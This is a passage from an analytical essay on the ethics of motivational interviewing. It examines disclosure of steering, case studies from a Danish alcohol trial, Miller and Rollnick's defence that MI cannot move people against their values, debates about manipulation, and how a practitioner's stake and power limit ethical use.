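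This is consistent with the developers' beliefs about autonomy, but it leaves out much of what the manual teaches. The early strategies are meant to tip the client's balance toward change. When the therapist summarizes, she repeats his statements in favor of change so that he hears them a third time, and she may include some of his reluctance so that he doesn't react against the summary. If he denies having a problem, she can exaggerate his denial until he takes some of it back. If he asks for her advice, the manual suggests that being a little "hard to get" can be useful. It also compares judging when to ask for a commitment with a salesperson's sense of when to close a deal.

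In *Motivational Enhancement Therapy*, Miller describes the therapy to counselors as "largely client centered, although planned and directed." The opening explanation prepares the client for the client-centered part but includes very little about the planning and directing.

Some of the steering is out in the open, though. Therapists recommend abstinence to every client. If a client with liver disease leans toward moderate drinking instead, the therapist tells him that she is worried about his choice and offers to explain why. He knows what she thinks and can argue with her. It would not take much to be equally open about the rest. The practitioner with the heavy drinker might say:

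"I think you'd be better off drinking less. I'll ask more about your reasons for cutting down than about your reasons for carrying on, and I'll repeat some of them back to you, because people are often more convinced by their own reasons than by mine. If you'd rather give both sides equal time, or not talk about this at all, you can tell me."

This would not stop the conversation from changing his behavior, and it doesn't need to. If he can really say no, it would largely answer the complaint that he never asked for change, because he would be agreeing to a conversation whose purpose he knows. He would also know which way her questions and summaries lean, although he still might not notice each time she picked up one remark and passed over another.

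Practitioners might worry that such an announcement would make the method less effective. A trial could test this by randomly assigning clients to hear either the fuller explanation or the usual one. If MI works by getting people to think about things they care about, it should work nearly as well when they know the plan. But if it works only while clients mistake the practitioner's selection for a fair picture of their own minds, knowing the plan would weaken it, and the critics would have a strong point.

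### Three first sessions in Denmark

Maagaard and Nielsen's study gives some idea of what a client would need to know. They had access to recordings from a Danish treatment trial of 341 first meetings between therapists and people aged 60 or over with alcohol use disorder. They transcribed a random sample of ten and chose three for close analysis because the clients differed in their readiness to change and their reasons for coming. The therapists' fidelity to MI was close to or above the recommended level, so these sessions were not obviously bad practice.

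Niklas, a retired factory worker, could go for months without drinking, then drank up to two bottles of spirits a day until what he called a "moral hangover" set in and he phoned the treatment center. He felt he had let people down. His therapist retold this as a story about someone who finds the resources to become the person he wants to be. Niklas wasn't sure it should be put that way, because he loved the taste of aquavit. When she described his phone calls as a strategy for getting on with what he really wanted to do, he told her, "That's both right and wrong, what you're saying," and explained how badly he missed the drink. Maagaard and Nielsen think he was looking for something like forgiveness after a fall rather than a permanent cure. If so, his therapist was pursuing a change he hadn't quite asked for, although he had come to her for help.

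Niklas could object to his therapist's interpretation because she put it into words. Clients have a harder time objecting to something a therapist leaves out. Maagaard and Nielsen also cite earlier work on MI by Carr and Smith, who found that therapists use even their pauses to guide what clients say next. A therapist's opening explanation could not cover every one of these pauses.

Clara had already decided that she needed treatment. Her therapist praised her for taking care of herself and for raising daughters who spoke up when something was wrong. The praise also steered her, but in a direction she had already chosen, and it is hard to find much fault with that.

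The session with Olive is more worrying. She was unsure whether to start treatment. The therapist asked what the worst thing about taking part would be, and then the best. Olive feared she would get nothing out of it and hoped for some tools to take home. The therapist summed this up by saying Olive was a little nervous about wasting her time but thought it might be worth a chance, then asked, "Shall we take the leap?" Olive agreed, and the therapist reminded her that she could withdraw at any point.

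Later, while explaining how people change, the therapist spoke as if she were Olive, describing a sweet daughter "who I really want to be a good mother for." Maagaard and Nielsen note that this may have been partly the therapist's own idea of Olive's feelings. When Olive vowed never to drink so much again, she added that other people had probably said the same thing. The therapist replied that Olive had firmly decided that things must be different. Maagaard and Nielsen conclude that therapists help construct a client's motivation as well as drawing on what is already there. This conflicts with Miller and Rollnick's description of MI as eliciting arguments the person already has.

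Three sessions chosen for their variety are not enough to establish how often this happens. The researchers worked from transcripts, so they had limited information about tone and pauses, and Olive's many short replies of "yes" might have been wholehearted or merely polite. She may also have been glad of the encouragement.

Even so, Olive's session shows a difficulty with relying on consent, because she agreed to treatment at the end of an exchange that favored agreeing. If a practitioner uses MI to obtain consent to MI, that consent can't do much to justify the method. The practitioner would need to explain the method and ask permission before starting to steer, but a new client may not yet know whether he wants to talk about changing.

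### When the practitioner doesn't notice either

Disclosure also requires the practitioner to be aware of her own influence. Gates and colleagues warn that an unskilled practitioner can put subtle pressure on a client's reasoning without either of them noticing. She might, for example, always put the two halves of a double-sided reflection in the same order. Clinicians are poor judges of their own MI skills, and Gates and colleagues cite a study of 134 practitioners in which a year of monthly feedback did little to make their self-assessments more accurate. A practitioner could therefore sincerely promise a client equal time for both sides and fail to provide it.

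A preference is easier to disclose. Gates and colleagues describe a veterinarian who favors a newer drug for a dog's skin disease, but the owner can't afford it and asks about cheaper drugs with worse side effects. The veterinarian might steer the owner by presenting the options selectively or sounding faintly disapproving. Gates and colleagues recommend that she either follow the owner's lead, as long as the animal's welfare allows it, or say openly that she would prefer something else. If she states her preference, the owner knows to treat her account of the options carefully. Gates and colleagues list informed consent among the ethical issues, but they rely more on practitioners to examine their own motives, for instance by asking whose interests they are serving. These questions are worth asking, but a practitioner who misjudges her own skills may also misjudge her motives.

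Veterinary work also complicates the idea of a client who has not asked for change. A dog's owner who agrees to a weight-loss plan has to put up with the begging, while the dog gets most of the benefit. Miller and Rollnick hold that MI should serve the client's interest, not someone else's. A veterinarian can meet that condition only by counting the owner's wish to look after the animal well as part of the owner's interest. That is plausible for many owners, but less so for a farmer deciding whether to pay for new biosecurity measures. Gates and colleagues want practitioners to acknowledge the burden openly and not to treat every hesitation as ambivalence. An owner who turns down treatment because of the cost may have made a decision. Gates and colleagues also think that if an animal is clearly suffering, the veterinarian should stop exploring the owner's ambivalence and, if necessary, stop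 using MI.

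## Can the method move people against their own values?

In the ethics chapter of the second edition of *Motivational Interviewing* (2002), Miller and Rollnick argue that the method cannot get people to act against their own values because it works only through those values. If they are right, a practitioner's blind spots are much less dangerous, since misjudging her influence may waste a client's time but won't lead him to act against his values.

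They don't think this resolves every ethical concern. They write that MI is about changing what a person wants, which makes it hard to judge by the usual standard. People normally judge a helper partly by whether she respected her client's wishes, but that is a poor test if she has also tried to change those wishes. They say they would worry about a practitioner who felt no ethical "itches" while using the method.

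### The argument from discrepancy

The defense runs roughly as follows:

1. MI changes people's behavior by making them notice a discrepancy between what they do and their own goals or values.
2. If someone's behavior doesn't conflict with anything he values more highly, MI has nothing to work on.
3. So MI changes his behavior only if he comes to see the change as serving something he values more highly.
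4. A change that someone makes for this reason does not violate his autonomy.
5. So MI cannot work in violation of a person's autonomy.

Miller and Rollnick present the first step as their understanding of how the method works, and the second as something they believe. They leave the fourth step implicit, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The heavy drinker with the quiet evenings doesn't want his daughter to remember him asleep at six o'clock, so the practitioner has a conflict to work with. If drinking threatened nothing he cared about, her questions wouldn't move him. The values have to be his own, so his doctor's disapproval matters only if he cares what his doctor thinks.

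Miller and Rollnick contrast motivational interviewing (MI) with methods that can work on someone who sees no reason to change. An employer can threaten to fire a worker who refuses treatment. Relatives can rehearse a surprise confrontation with a drinker and announce what they will do if he doesn't enter a clinic. These methods override what the person wants, whereas MI, on their account, leads him to want a change because it fits goals he already has.

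One of Rollnick's cases in the same chapter is an example. A woman asked him for ways to control her gambling and rated the importance of changing at 9. He asked why she hadn't said 2, and she replied that her husband was threatening to leave her. The 9 turned out to be her husband's rating, and her own was 2. She had once managed a large store, was bored and lonely as a housewife, and went to the casino to fill the time. They spent two sessions on how to make her life fuller, and six months later the gambling problem had resolved.

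Rollnick looked for a motive that was her own, as the defense requires, but he did so because he had a hunch that something was wrong. A practitioner without that hunch would have taken her for a highly motivated client and started planning. It also isn't obvious that the 9 reflected only her husband's wishes, since she may have badly wanted to stay married.

The fourth step is doubtful as a general claim. A therapist who lies to a client about his liver tests may get him to stop drinking for the sake of his health, which he may well value above drinking, but she has still deceived him. MI doesn't permit lying, but the practitioner's methods still need their own defense.

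The second step has become weaker. In 2002 the behavior had to conflict with something the person values *more highly*. The third edition requires only that the change be "in some way consistent with the client's own goals or values." The drinker values both his daughter's good opinion and the two hours when nobody wants anything from him. Even if the two hours matter more to him, drinking less is still "in some way" consistent with his values. Nearly everyone cares about health, family or money, so nearly any change a counselor might suggest would pass. The later version is probably true, but it gives clients very little protection. To protect them, Miller and Rollnick need the 2002 version, which is harder to establish.

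### Support from a theory of motivation

*Motivational Interviewing and Self–Determination Theory* (Markland, Ryan and colleagues, 2005) connects MI with a theory that Richard Ryan developed with Edward Deci. Rollnick was one of the paper's four authors, so the assessment comes partly from within MI. According to the theory, people tend to align their behavior and values if others help them feel capable, free to choose and cared for.

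Self-determination theory ranks motives by how fully a person endorses them. The drinker might cut down because a court will punish him if he doesn't (external regulation), because he would otherwise be ashamed of himself (introjected regulation), or because he wants to be awake for his daughter and thinks that is worth the effort (identified regulation). Identified regulation becomes integrated when it also fits with the rest of what he cares about. Only identified and integrated regulation, along with doing something for its own enjoyment, count as autonomous.

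This theory helps the defense because it holds that a person can act autonomously on someone else's advice if he agrees with it. It does not equate autonomy with freedom from influence, so a practitioner's steering does not by itself make a client's choice any less his own. Markland and colleagues argue that MI encourages autonomous motives by avoiding confrontation, leaving decisions to clients and drawing out their own reasons.

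They also cite some encouraging evidence. Severely obese patients who had more autonomous reasons for joining a weight-loss program kept more of the weight off, and patients whose counselors supported their autonomy were more likely to develop such reasons. In another study, researchers randomly assigned people with drug or alcohol dependence to usual treatment or to group MI informed by the theory. Compared with people in usual treatment, those in the MI groups felt that their treatment gave more support to their autonomy.

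Findings like these are evidence against the charge that MI pressures people. They are weaker evidence about influence that clients don't notice, because the researchers rely on how free people feel. A man who knows that his counselor is pushing him can report it on a questionnaire, but he can't report which of his remarks she passes over if he hasn't noticed.

Markland and colleagues also raise a problem for the defense. They call developing discrepancy a potential "double-edged sword," because a client who sees that he is falling short of his values may bully himself into changing. "I don't want her to remember me like that" could express love for his daughter or disgust with himself, and probably some of both. According to the theory, change that comes from shame is less stable and brings tension. In one laboratory study, people tended to pressure themselves to do a task when experimenters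 did only one of three things: give a good reason for it, acknowledge how people felt about it, or emphasize that they had a choice.

A practitioner could therefore expose a real discrepancy between a client's behavior and values and still leave the client acting under pressure. Markland and colleagues reply that one could argue this wouldn't be MI. More usefully, they also recommend emphasizing personal choice and not applying the techniques mechanically.

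A practitioner can't tell from change talk alone what kind of motive lies behind it. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* points out that guilt can produce change talk too. Amrhein rated "I need to stop" as a strong expression of need, whatever the motive. According to *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*, practitioners who press for as much change talk as possible will probably get worse results and reduce the client's autonomy. Yet in the chapter after their defense, Miller and Rollnick tell trainees that change talk is "a beacon toward which to steer." A trainee who follows that advice literally will encourage change talk that comes from guilt as readily as change talk that comes from love.

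### Crowding out good reasons

Isra Black, of York Law School, and two co-authors have argued that the defense misdescribes what MI can do. Black and Forsberg (2014), in *Would it be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent*, considered MI in conversations about organ donation and concluded that nobody could guarantee it would never be manipulative. Black and Helgason (2018), in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, and Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, explain why. A practitioner may influence a client's behavior by reinforcing anything he says in favor of a choice, whether or not it expresses something he deeply values. He may then give too little attention to good reasons against the choice.

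Suppose the drinker says, mostly to be agreeable, "I guess I'd save a bit of money." He doesn't care much about money. The practitioner asks what he might do with it, he mentions a trip to the coast, and she asks about the trip. Ten minutes later he is happily picturing it, and he has said nothing more about his fear that he couldn't get through the week without his evenings. That fear might be well founded, because he may need another source of rest before he gives up the one he has. If he now agrees to stop, he has chosen freely in the sense that nobody forced him, but he has not really thought about the main reason against it.

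The amount of change talk hardly predicted behavior in Magill and colleagues' pooled studies, which suggests that eliciting it would have little lasting effect. But clients who voiced less sustain talk did somewhat better. That may only mean that nobody had provoked them into arguing, or it may mean that they had thought less about their reasons for staying the same, which is what worries Black, Forsberg and Helgason.

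They take their definition of manipulation from the political theorist Martin Wilkinson. On his account, a manipulator intentionally violates another person's autonomy by "subverting and insulting" that person's ability to make decisions. Manipulation is insulting in that the manipulator treats her victim as someone to get around rather than reason with. The practitioner certainly acts intentionally, but whether she subverts the drinker's judgment depends on whether her questions help him think or keep him from thinking about something that matters.

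The definition makes all manipulation a violation of autonomy, which not everyone accepts. In a blog post on nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that leave all the options open, Wilkinson himself allows that people who agree to a nudge might be manipulated without their autonomy being violated. Nys and Engelen (2017) also argue in *Judging Nudging* that some manipulative nudges preserve autonomy. If so, a drinker who agrees to the practitioner's plan after she explains it fully has much less to complain about, even if her selective questions still affect him in ways he doesn't notice.

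Philosophers disagree widely about which kinds of influence are manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, says that a statement or action can be manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. An MI client reflects a good deal, but mainly on one side, so whether MI is manipulative in Sunstein's sense depends largely on whether that is sufficient. Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, holds that manipulators are negligent because they don't choose their method of influence for its potential to reveal reasons. The practitioner's question about the daughter passes Klenk's test quite easily, since it helps the man see a reason he has. The practitioner's decision not to discuss the evenings does worse, because she makes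 it to keep a reason from becoming stronger.

None of these definitions makes MI as a whole manipulative, and the clearest cases probably count as manipulation under all three. For example, a practitioner manipulates a drinker under any of them if she knows he has a serious reason not to stop yet and steers him away from discussing it because of that.

### "The person's own motivations"

In *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, an online question-and-answer session with Miller and Rollnick, a practitioner asks how to balance a patient's autonomy with eliciting change talk. Miller replies that autonomy is a fact and that practitioners cannot "give" it to anyone. He sees no conflict because practitioners elicit the person's own motives and ideas about change.

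The drinker brought up his daughter himself, and what he said about her was sincere. This makes MI better than a lecture full of somebody else's reasons. But his own motives also include his reasons for drinking, and the practitioner deliberately draws out fewer of those. This selection can misrepresent him, just as a newspaper can misrepresent a politician using only her own words if it prints the half of her answer that suits it.

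Miller's claim that autonomy is a fact is also less reassuring than it sounds. He means that people make their own choices whatever a counselor says, so he tells practitioners they needn't feel responsible for making anyone change. But a man who buys a car after the dealer has painted over the rust also makes his own choice, and he can still object to how the dealer influenced it. A client could object to a counselor's influence in the same way.

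Another reader asks whether eliciting change talk is often just disguised advice. Miller again says that autonomy is a fact, and adds that everyone who walks into a smoking clinic knows what the staff want. Rollnick replies, "That tension is for real," and imagines a woman addicted to heroin who supports herself through prostitution and loves her daughter. He says he wouldn't feel a need to disguise his advice. He would work hard to build a relationship, ask permission to give the advice, stress that the choice was hers and listen to what she made of it. Rollnick's answer seems better, because open advice gives her something to disagree with.

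A defender of MI could make a stronger reply than Miller's by arguing that the drinker does not arrive with a balanced view. He is tired by six and the bottle is in the kitchen, while the harm to his daughter is spread over years. His reasons for drinking already get plenty of attention, so a conversation that dwells on his reasons for stopping might leave him with a fairer picture.

That argument is quite convincing about addiction, where craving can push other considerations aside. It is less convincing about decisions in which nothing comparable distorts a person's thinking, such as whether a frail patient should have another operation. The practitioner must also judge which of a client's reasons have had too much attention, and she could mistake a reason she dislikes for a distortion. To find out, she would have to explore that reason fully with the client, but MI practitioners are trained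 not to do this.

### What failures can't show

MI often fails, even when skilled counselors deliver it. That is roughly what should happen if the defense is right, since the method relies on a conflict between clients' behavior and their values, and some clients will have no such conflict. Black and Helgason accept that these failures support the defense to some extent, but they point out that MI could still have manipulated other people.

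Almost every kind of influence fails with most people. Few of those who see an advertisement buy the product, but that doesn't show that the buyers acted on their deepest values. Suppose that 100 drinkers have a session of MI and 20 cut down afterwards. The lack of change in the other 80 doesn't show how the 20 came to change. Perhaps 15 of them noticed a conflict that really mattered to them, and the other 5 agreed to something they would have rejected if they had thought about it for longer. The trial's result would be the same if all 20 had noticed such a conflict.

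Asking the 20 afterwards wouldn't settle it, because they would probably give the reasons the practitioner had just helped them put into words. Black and Helgason say it may be hard to tell whether MI has manipulated someone unless one knew enough about the person's values and beliefs beforehand.

A trial could test whether MI moves people against their own values. Some time before any counseling, an interviewer not involved in the treatment would ask clients what matters most to them and how the target behavior helps or harms it. The researchers would then randomly assign clients to MI or to a conversation that gave equal attention to the reasons for and against change. If Miller and Rollnick are right, clients whose answers favored staying as they were should change their behavior no more after MI than after the balanced conversation.

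If it did change them more, the researchers would still have to explain why. A client may have discovered in the session that he cares about his daughter more than he realized, and people are entitled to such discoveries. The researchers could ask him again after six months whether he was glad of the change and what he thought of his earlier reasons. The first interview would still be a rough measure, because few people will tell a stranger that wine matters more to them than their child. The researchers would probably miss some of the clients they most wanted to study.

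### The bookmaker and the oncologist

A second argument would apply even if MI never distorted anyone's thinking. A practitioner has to choose what to steer clients toward, and Black and Forsberg argue that the spirit of MI, particularly its respect for autonomy and its compassion, doesn't establish which target behaviors are acceptable.

They imagine a bookmaker who uses MI to encourage a thrill-seeking customer to place bets that could win him a fortune but will probably lose him a lot of money. The customer loves the thrill, so the bookmaker can claim to be respecting his wishes. The discrepancy defense doesn't rule this out either. If the customer values excitement more than security and has been living cautiously, the bookmaker can point out a genuine conflict between the customer's behavior and values, but most people would still object to using MI this way.

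Compassion is a better safeguard against the bookmaker, who wants the customer's money. But compassion describes the practitioner's motive, and well-meaning people make mistakes. Black and Forsberg's second example is an oncologist trained in MI who steers a patient toward another cycle of chemotherapy. He sincerely believes it is best for her, although much counts against it, perhaps including what she wants from the time she has left.

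Miller has described a mistake of this kind, with much less at stake. A newspaper cartoonist who depended on meditation for his ideas could not get a man's face out of his mind, and he asked for hypnosis. Miller knew that the research favored cognitive-behavioral methods and persuaded him to try those. After several sessions the problem was getting worse, so Miller agreed to hypnotize him. The images stopped after one session of hypnosis, which the client had wanted from the start, even though Miller had good intentions and good evidence for his own choice. Miller and Rollnick acknowledge that when practitioner and client disagree, the case for using MI assumes that the practitioner's judgment of the client's interests has some independent, objective value.

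The two principles might work better together, with compassion ruling out the bookmaker and respect for autonomy restraining the oncologist. Black and Forsberg reply by changing the second example. Suppose the oncologist is right that more chemotherapy would be best for his patient, but she has decided against it. Compassion gives him a reason to seek her consent, and respect for her autonomy gives him a reason to leave her alone. If he uses MI to change her mind, he is being paternalistic, overriding her wishes for her own good. Paternalism is a serious matter in medical ethics, but the spirit of MI doesn't establish which principle should take priority.

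This criticism is fair if the spirit is taken as a complete guide, but Miller and Rollnick don't rely on it alone. They also restrict MI where the practitioner stands to gain or has power over the client, even if the change would fit the client's values. Those restrictions would stop the bookmaker but not obviously the oncologist, who may gain nothing from another cycle of treatment and can't force it on the patient.

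Black and Forsberg ask practitioners to accept that MI may sometimes manipulate, and to weigh that risk against the benefit in each setting, as they themselves do for organ donation and HIV care. They don't conclude that people should stop using MI, and they ask practitioners to compare it with the alternatives, which include doing nothing and letting each practitioner improvise. MI may be the better option. A doctor who lectures the cancer patient about her survival chances could treat her judgment with less respect than one who uses MI.

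They add that individual practitioners and institutions should not decide on their own which uses are permissible. That makes sense for broad questions, such as whether a clinic should use MI to encourage people to take their medication. It is harder to follow in the oncologist's case, because the right answer depends on what this patient wants and why, and the oncologist will probably be the one who has to ask her.

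## Why does a practitioner's stake in the outcome matter?

In the ethics chapter of the 2002 edition of *Motivational Interviewing*, Miller and Rollnick distinguish situations that should make a practitioner cautious from those that should stop her from using MI. The distinction depends mainly on what she stands to gain from the client's choice and what she can do to him if he refuses. For example, a bookmaker's profit from a customer's reckless bet is enough to rule out MI, even if the bet fits the customer's values, and even though they believe the method can't move anyone against those values.

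### Compassion, opinion and investment

Miller and Rollnick point out that a counselor can be indifferent to a client's choice in three ways. She may lack compassion, meaning that she doesn't care what happens to him. She may lack an opinion, meaning that she cares but can't tell which choice would be better for him. Or she may lack an investment, or stake, meaning that she gains or loses nothing by his choice.

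A practitioner can have compassion, an opinion, or a stake in the outcome without having the other two. A bookmaker has a stake but no compassion, while an oncologist who favors more chemotherapy has compassion and an opinion but perhaps no stake. The chapter assumes that counselors have compassion and advises those who have lost it to change careers.

Money is the most obvious kind of stake. A salesperson loses a commission if the customer walks away, and an intake worker at a for-profit clinic has a similar interest in admissions. Some of the chapter's examples are less obvious. An army recruiter's performance review depends partly on how many people enlist. A doctor works for a managed care organization that pays bonuses to physicians who order few expensive tests, and a patient with persistent pain asks her for several. A counselor in private practice who needs more clients meets a man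 with obsessive-compulsive disorder. She could treat him reasonably well, but she knows a colleague who specializes in the disorder. The man says he likes her and doesn't want another referral. Since his preference would also benefit her, she could easily overlook her stake.

Other stakes are symbolic. A counselor who has recently stopped drinking may identify too closely with a client and press him to do the same. Some professionals measure their own worth by their clients' results. Staff at a family planning center, or at a prenatal clinic for women who use alcohol, may hope for a particular outcome because of deeply held values. Relationships create stakes too. A woman who tries MI with her husband to change his drinking will have to live with the result. Therapists ordinarily avoid treating people they know for this sort of reason.

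On a definition this broad, nearly every practitioner has some stake, since a good counselor is pleased when a client does well. One way to distinguish that pleasure from a symbolic stake is to ask how the counselor would feel if the client did well in a way that gave her no credit. If the heavy drinker cut down after talking to his sister, a compassionate counselor would be glad, but one whose pride depended on his recovery would be a little disappointed. The counselor in recovery might be uneasy about a client who learned to drink moderately, however healthy he became. The chapter doesn't include this question, and few people would answer it about themselves with complete honesty, but it helps explain why caring about a client is not in itself a conflict of interest.

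### What a stake does to an opinion

Miller and Rollnick write that a stake brings the "independent objective value" of a practitioner's opinion into question. If the intake worker recommends admission even to people who don't need it, the client can't learn from her recommendation whether he does. She may not realize she is doing this, because people easily believe what it benefits them to believe.

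People usually trust advice less when it comes from someone with a stake in the outcome. A car buyer knows why the dealer praises the car, so he reads some reviews. This is harder in MI, where the practitioner's opinion can reach the client through what she asks and what she repeats. An intake worker with a stake in admissions might draw out a client's fear of relapse without exploring his doubts about residential treatment. He would then hear himself give the reasons for admission, with no sales pitch to make him wary. Miller and Rollnick don't make this argument, but it seems the best reason for holding MI to a stricter standard than ordinary selling.

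A practitioner's stake in the outcome often helps clients, but it usually rewards the same choice for every client, while what is good for clients varies. A nurse who gets blamed for relapses will probably pay attention, and a clinic that earns a fee for every patient who stays sober has a reason to do good work. But the clinic would also gain by talking a client into abstinence when he would have done just as well by cutting down.

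Miller once sat on a flight beside a woman who sold private jets to executives, most of whom didn't really need one. She told him that the key was to convince them that a jet offered more prestige and convenience than commercial flights, and so was in their best interests. When he explained some parallels he saw with his own work, she began asking for every detail of his method. He felt "smoke alarms" and hid behind his laptop. Her account of her customers' best interests shows how easily a seller can describe her own gain as the customer's.

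### Adding power

Practitioners also differ in how much they can do to a client who says no. A counselor who has just met a client and offers only a consultation has little power beyond what her role gives her, while a parole officer may be able to send a client back to prison. The officer can decide not to use that power, but Miller and Rollnick argue that simply having it can be coercive when she and the client disagree. They therefore ask for particular caution when a practitioner has this kind of power over a client.

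The 2002 edition of *Motivational Interviewing* combines disagreement, stakes and power in a chart of seven situations, which run from the least to the most ethically complicated:

| What the practitioner and client want | Does she have a stake? | Does she have power over his choice? | Is MI appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has no clear opinion | No | No | Yes |
| She has an opinion, and he wants the same thing | No | No | Yes |
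| She has an opinion, and he wants something else | No | No | With care |
| She has an opinion, and he wants something else | No | Yes | With care |
| She has an opinion, and he wants something else | Yes, but it doesn't conflict with his best interests | No | With care |
| She has an opinion, and he wants something else | Yes, and it conflicts with his best interests | No | No |
| She has an opinion, and he wants something else | Yes, and it conflicts with his best interests | Yes | No |

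Disagreement or power alone calls only for care. The chart omits some combinations, but the chapter's text settles two of them. A practitioner shouldn't use MI when her stake conflicts with the client's best interests, whether or not the client agrees with her. That rule would stop the counselor with too few clients from using MI to keep the man who likes her, if her colleague would treat him better. A practitioner also shouldn't use MI when she has both power and a stake, even if her stake matches the client's interests. An employer interviewing a job applicant has both, as does a detective interviewing a suspect.

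The chapter gives no detailed reason for forbidding the combination of a stake in the outcome and power over the client, but it is easy to suggest one. If the counselor has only a stake, the client can still leave. If she has only power, he may not be able to leave, but he can at least hope that she is acting in his interest. If she has both, he can't count on being able to leave or on her acting in his interest.

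Miller and Rollnick then give practitioners four guidelines:

1. If there is tension in the relationship, or something feels ethically wrong, clarify what the client wants and what you want.
2. If you and the client disagree about what is best for him, reconsider and negotiate what to work on, and tell him your concerns and hopes.
3. The greater your stake in a particular outcome, the less appropriate it is to use MI. It is clearly inappropriate if your stake may conflict with the client's best interests.
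4. The more power you have over the client, the more careful you should be. If you also have a stake, don't use MI.

The first two guidelines treat disagreement as something to talk through. Rollnick did this with a young woman who came to him about panic attacks. At each session she raised a new concern, such as anorexia, her attraction to a woman at work, or her shyness around men, and he could no longer tell what she wanted from him. He told her he was confused and asked. They agreed on two goals, one of which was the panic, and the attacks subsided over the next few sessions.

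Some evidence also supports asking clients what they want. In one alcohol program, clients filled in a questionnaire at intake about what they hoped to get from treatment. Those who later said they had received it also had better drinking outcomes. People who are doing well may remember their treatment more kindly, so this doesn't show that getting what they asked for improved their outcomes.

Telling the client about a stake doesn't solve the problem in the same way. The guidelines don't allow an intake worker to use MI just because she has disclosed her bonus. Disclosure would help the client discount what she says, but she would still choose which of his reasons to draw out.

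### One patient in three settings

Miller and Rollnick use the case of a man with schizophrenia to show how stakes and power change their verdict. He has just been diagnosed, and his psychiatrist explains how the medication works and why he should take it regularly. She then uses the style of MI to discuss the advantages and disadvantages of taking it. Miller and Rollnick call this entirely appropriate. As they describe the case, the psychiatrist has an opinion but no stake or special power. Psychiatrists in many places can have a patient detained, and one who might do so would need to take more care. It also helps that this psychiatrist discusses the disadvantages, which a practitioner intent on eliciting change talk might avoid.

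Later, the man has had several crises, each shortly after he stopped taking the medication. A community nurse now visits him at home. If he stops again, she may get a call in the middle of the night, and she will have to do extra paperwork and bring in other professionals. If he goes back to the hospital, it will reflect badly on her. So she has a stake, but Miller and Rollnick judge her stake consistent with his best interests, and she has no significant power over him. They think it is acceptable for her to use MI to encourage him to take the medication.

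In the last version, the man has had a psychotic episode, committed several minor crimes during it, and risked his life in a confrontation with police. A forensic unit has admitted him against his will. After three weeks he is stable, but he still doesn't want to take his medication, which is the main obstacle to discharging him. The unit is full, and the courts are pressing it to admit people from a long waiting list. The physician in charge asks a social worker trained in MI to persuade him to take the medication so that somebody else can have the bed. Miller and Rollnick consider this unethical, whether or not leaving would be good for him, because the staff have both a stake in the outcome and the power to decide what happens to him.

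This verdict is harder to accept than the others, because he may have more to gain than before, now that taking the medication would let him go home. The rule forbids a respectful style of conversation just when the alternatives may be bargaining, repeated orders or another month on the unit. But under the rule, staff don't have to judge whether discharge would be good for him, which is a practical advantage because staff who badly need the bed would probably say yes.

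The social worker could instead tell him plainly that the unit wants the bed and that the doctors will discharge him if he takes the medication. She could then go through its likely benefits and side effects and listen to what he says. He would still be under pressure, but he would know where it came from. The unit could also ask an outsider with no stake in the bed to talk to him.

### Can a stake ever be harmless?

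Miller and Rollnick say that when either of two choices would serve a client's interests and fit his values, but only one benefits the practitioner, she shouldn't use MI to tip him toward that one. This seems at first to conflict with the chapter's approval of the nurse, who may steer her patient toward a choice even though she too gains from it.

The two judgments are consistent if the patient's choices are not equally good for him. He has had a crisis each time he stopped the medication, so the nurse would have a reason to encourage him to stay on it even if nobody phoned her at night. If two choices are equally good for the client, a practitioner without a stake would have no reason to prefer either, so a practitioner who steers the client toward the one that benefits her would be doing it for her own sake.

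That distinction depends on someone judging correctly whether the choices are equal, and a stake is likely to distort that judgment. Suppose the medication leaves the man so drowsy that he can no longer work. The choice is then much closer, but a nurse who dreads the night calls may not see that. The chapter says that either the interviewer or "a reasonable observer" can judge whether a stake conflicts with the client's interests, but it matters a great deal which of them judges when the interviewer has the stake. In the original case, the nurse's position is fairly safe because she can point to the man's record of crises, and because a psychiatrist who doesn't take the night calls has reached the same view.

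Miller's own research team had fallen behind in recruiting patients for a clinical trial, and patients were declining for various reasons, when someone suggested using MI in recruitment. Miller and Rollnick call this use of MI unethical. One could argue that taking part was good for the patients, since every group in the trial would receive an active treatment that could reasonably be expected to help, but nobody could separate that argument from the investigators' need for participants.

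According to Miller and Rollnick's chart, this case should have called only for care, because the researchers' stake arguably matched the patients' interests and the example mentions no power over the patients. The refusal makes more sense if a stake is tolerable only when someone without that stake can confirm that the choice is better for this particular client. Miller and Rollnick don't state such a condition, but it would explain why they trust the nurse and not the research team. An ethics committee's approval would not meet this condition, because a committee can find a trial acceptable for patients in general without finding that a given patient would do better in the trial than outside it.

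### When somebody else has the stake

A practitioner with no stake in the outcome may still work for someone who has one. An attorney asked Rollnick to talk to a client whose leg had been paralyzed in a car accident. The client had no job and had not had a second child, but she didn't connect either fact to her injury. The attorney wanted Rollnick to use MI to persuade her that there was a connection, which would affect the damages they could claim from the other driver. The attorney stood to benefit from a larger award. Rollnick refused, partly because he thought that persuading her would not necessarily serve her best interests.

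A larger award might also have helped her, so the attorney's stake did not simply conflict with hers. But Rollnick would have been changing what she believed about her own past, which is different from helping her decide what to do. She might have kept seeing her life as more damaged than she had thought, long after spending the money. If the case had gone to court, she might also have given sincere but less reliable testimony.

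Rollnick was more willing to help another attorney, whose clients kept changing their minds. She had to bill them for the time this took, and she wanted to help them reach clear decisions so that their cases could proceed. He and Miller trained her, but told her not to use MI on the other side's clients, since her interests would usually conflict with theirs. Her stake was mainly in her own clients reaching a decision, and she had no obvious reason to prefer one decision to another. She would have had such a reason if settling a case had paid her better than taking it to trial.

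Both cases involve one client and one lawyer. Institutions complicate the question further, because the party who wants the change is often a court, a school or a parent who isn't in the room. A school counselor might have no personal stake in whether a pupil attends more regularly, while the school has a considerable one that we would miss if we looked only at what the counselor gains.

### What a probation officer can say

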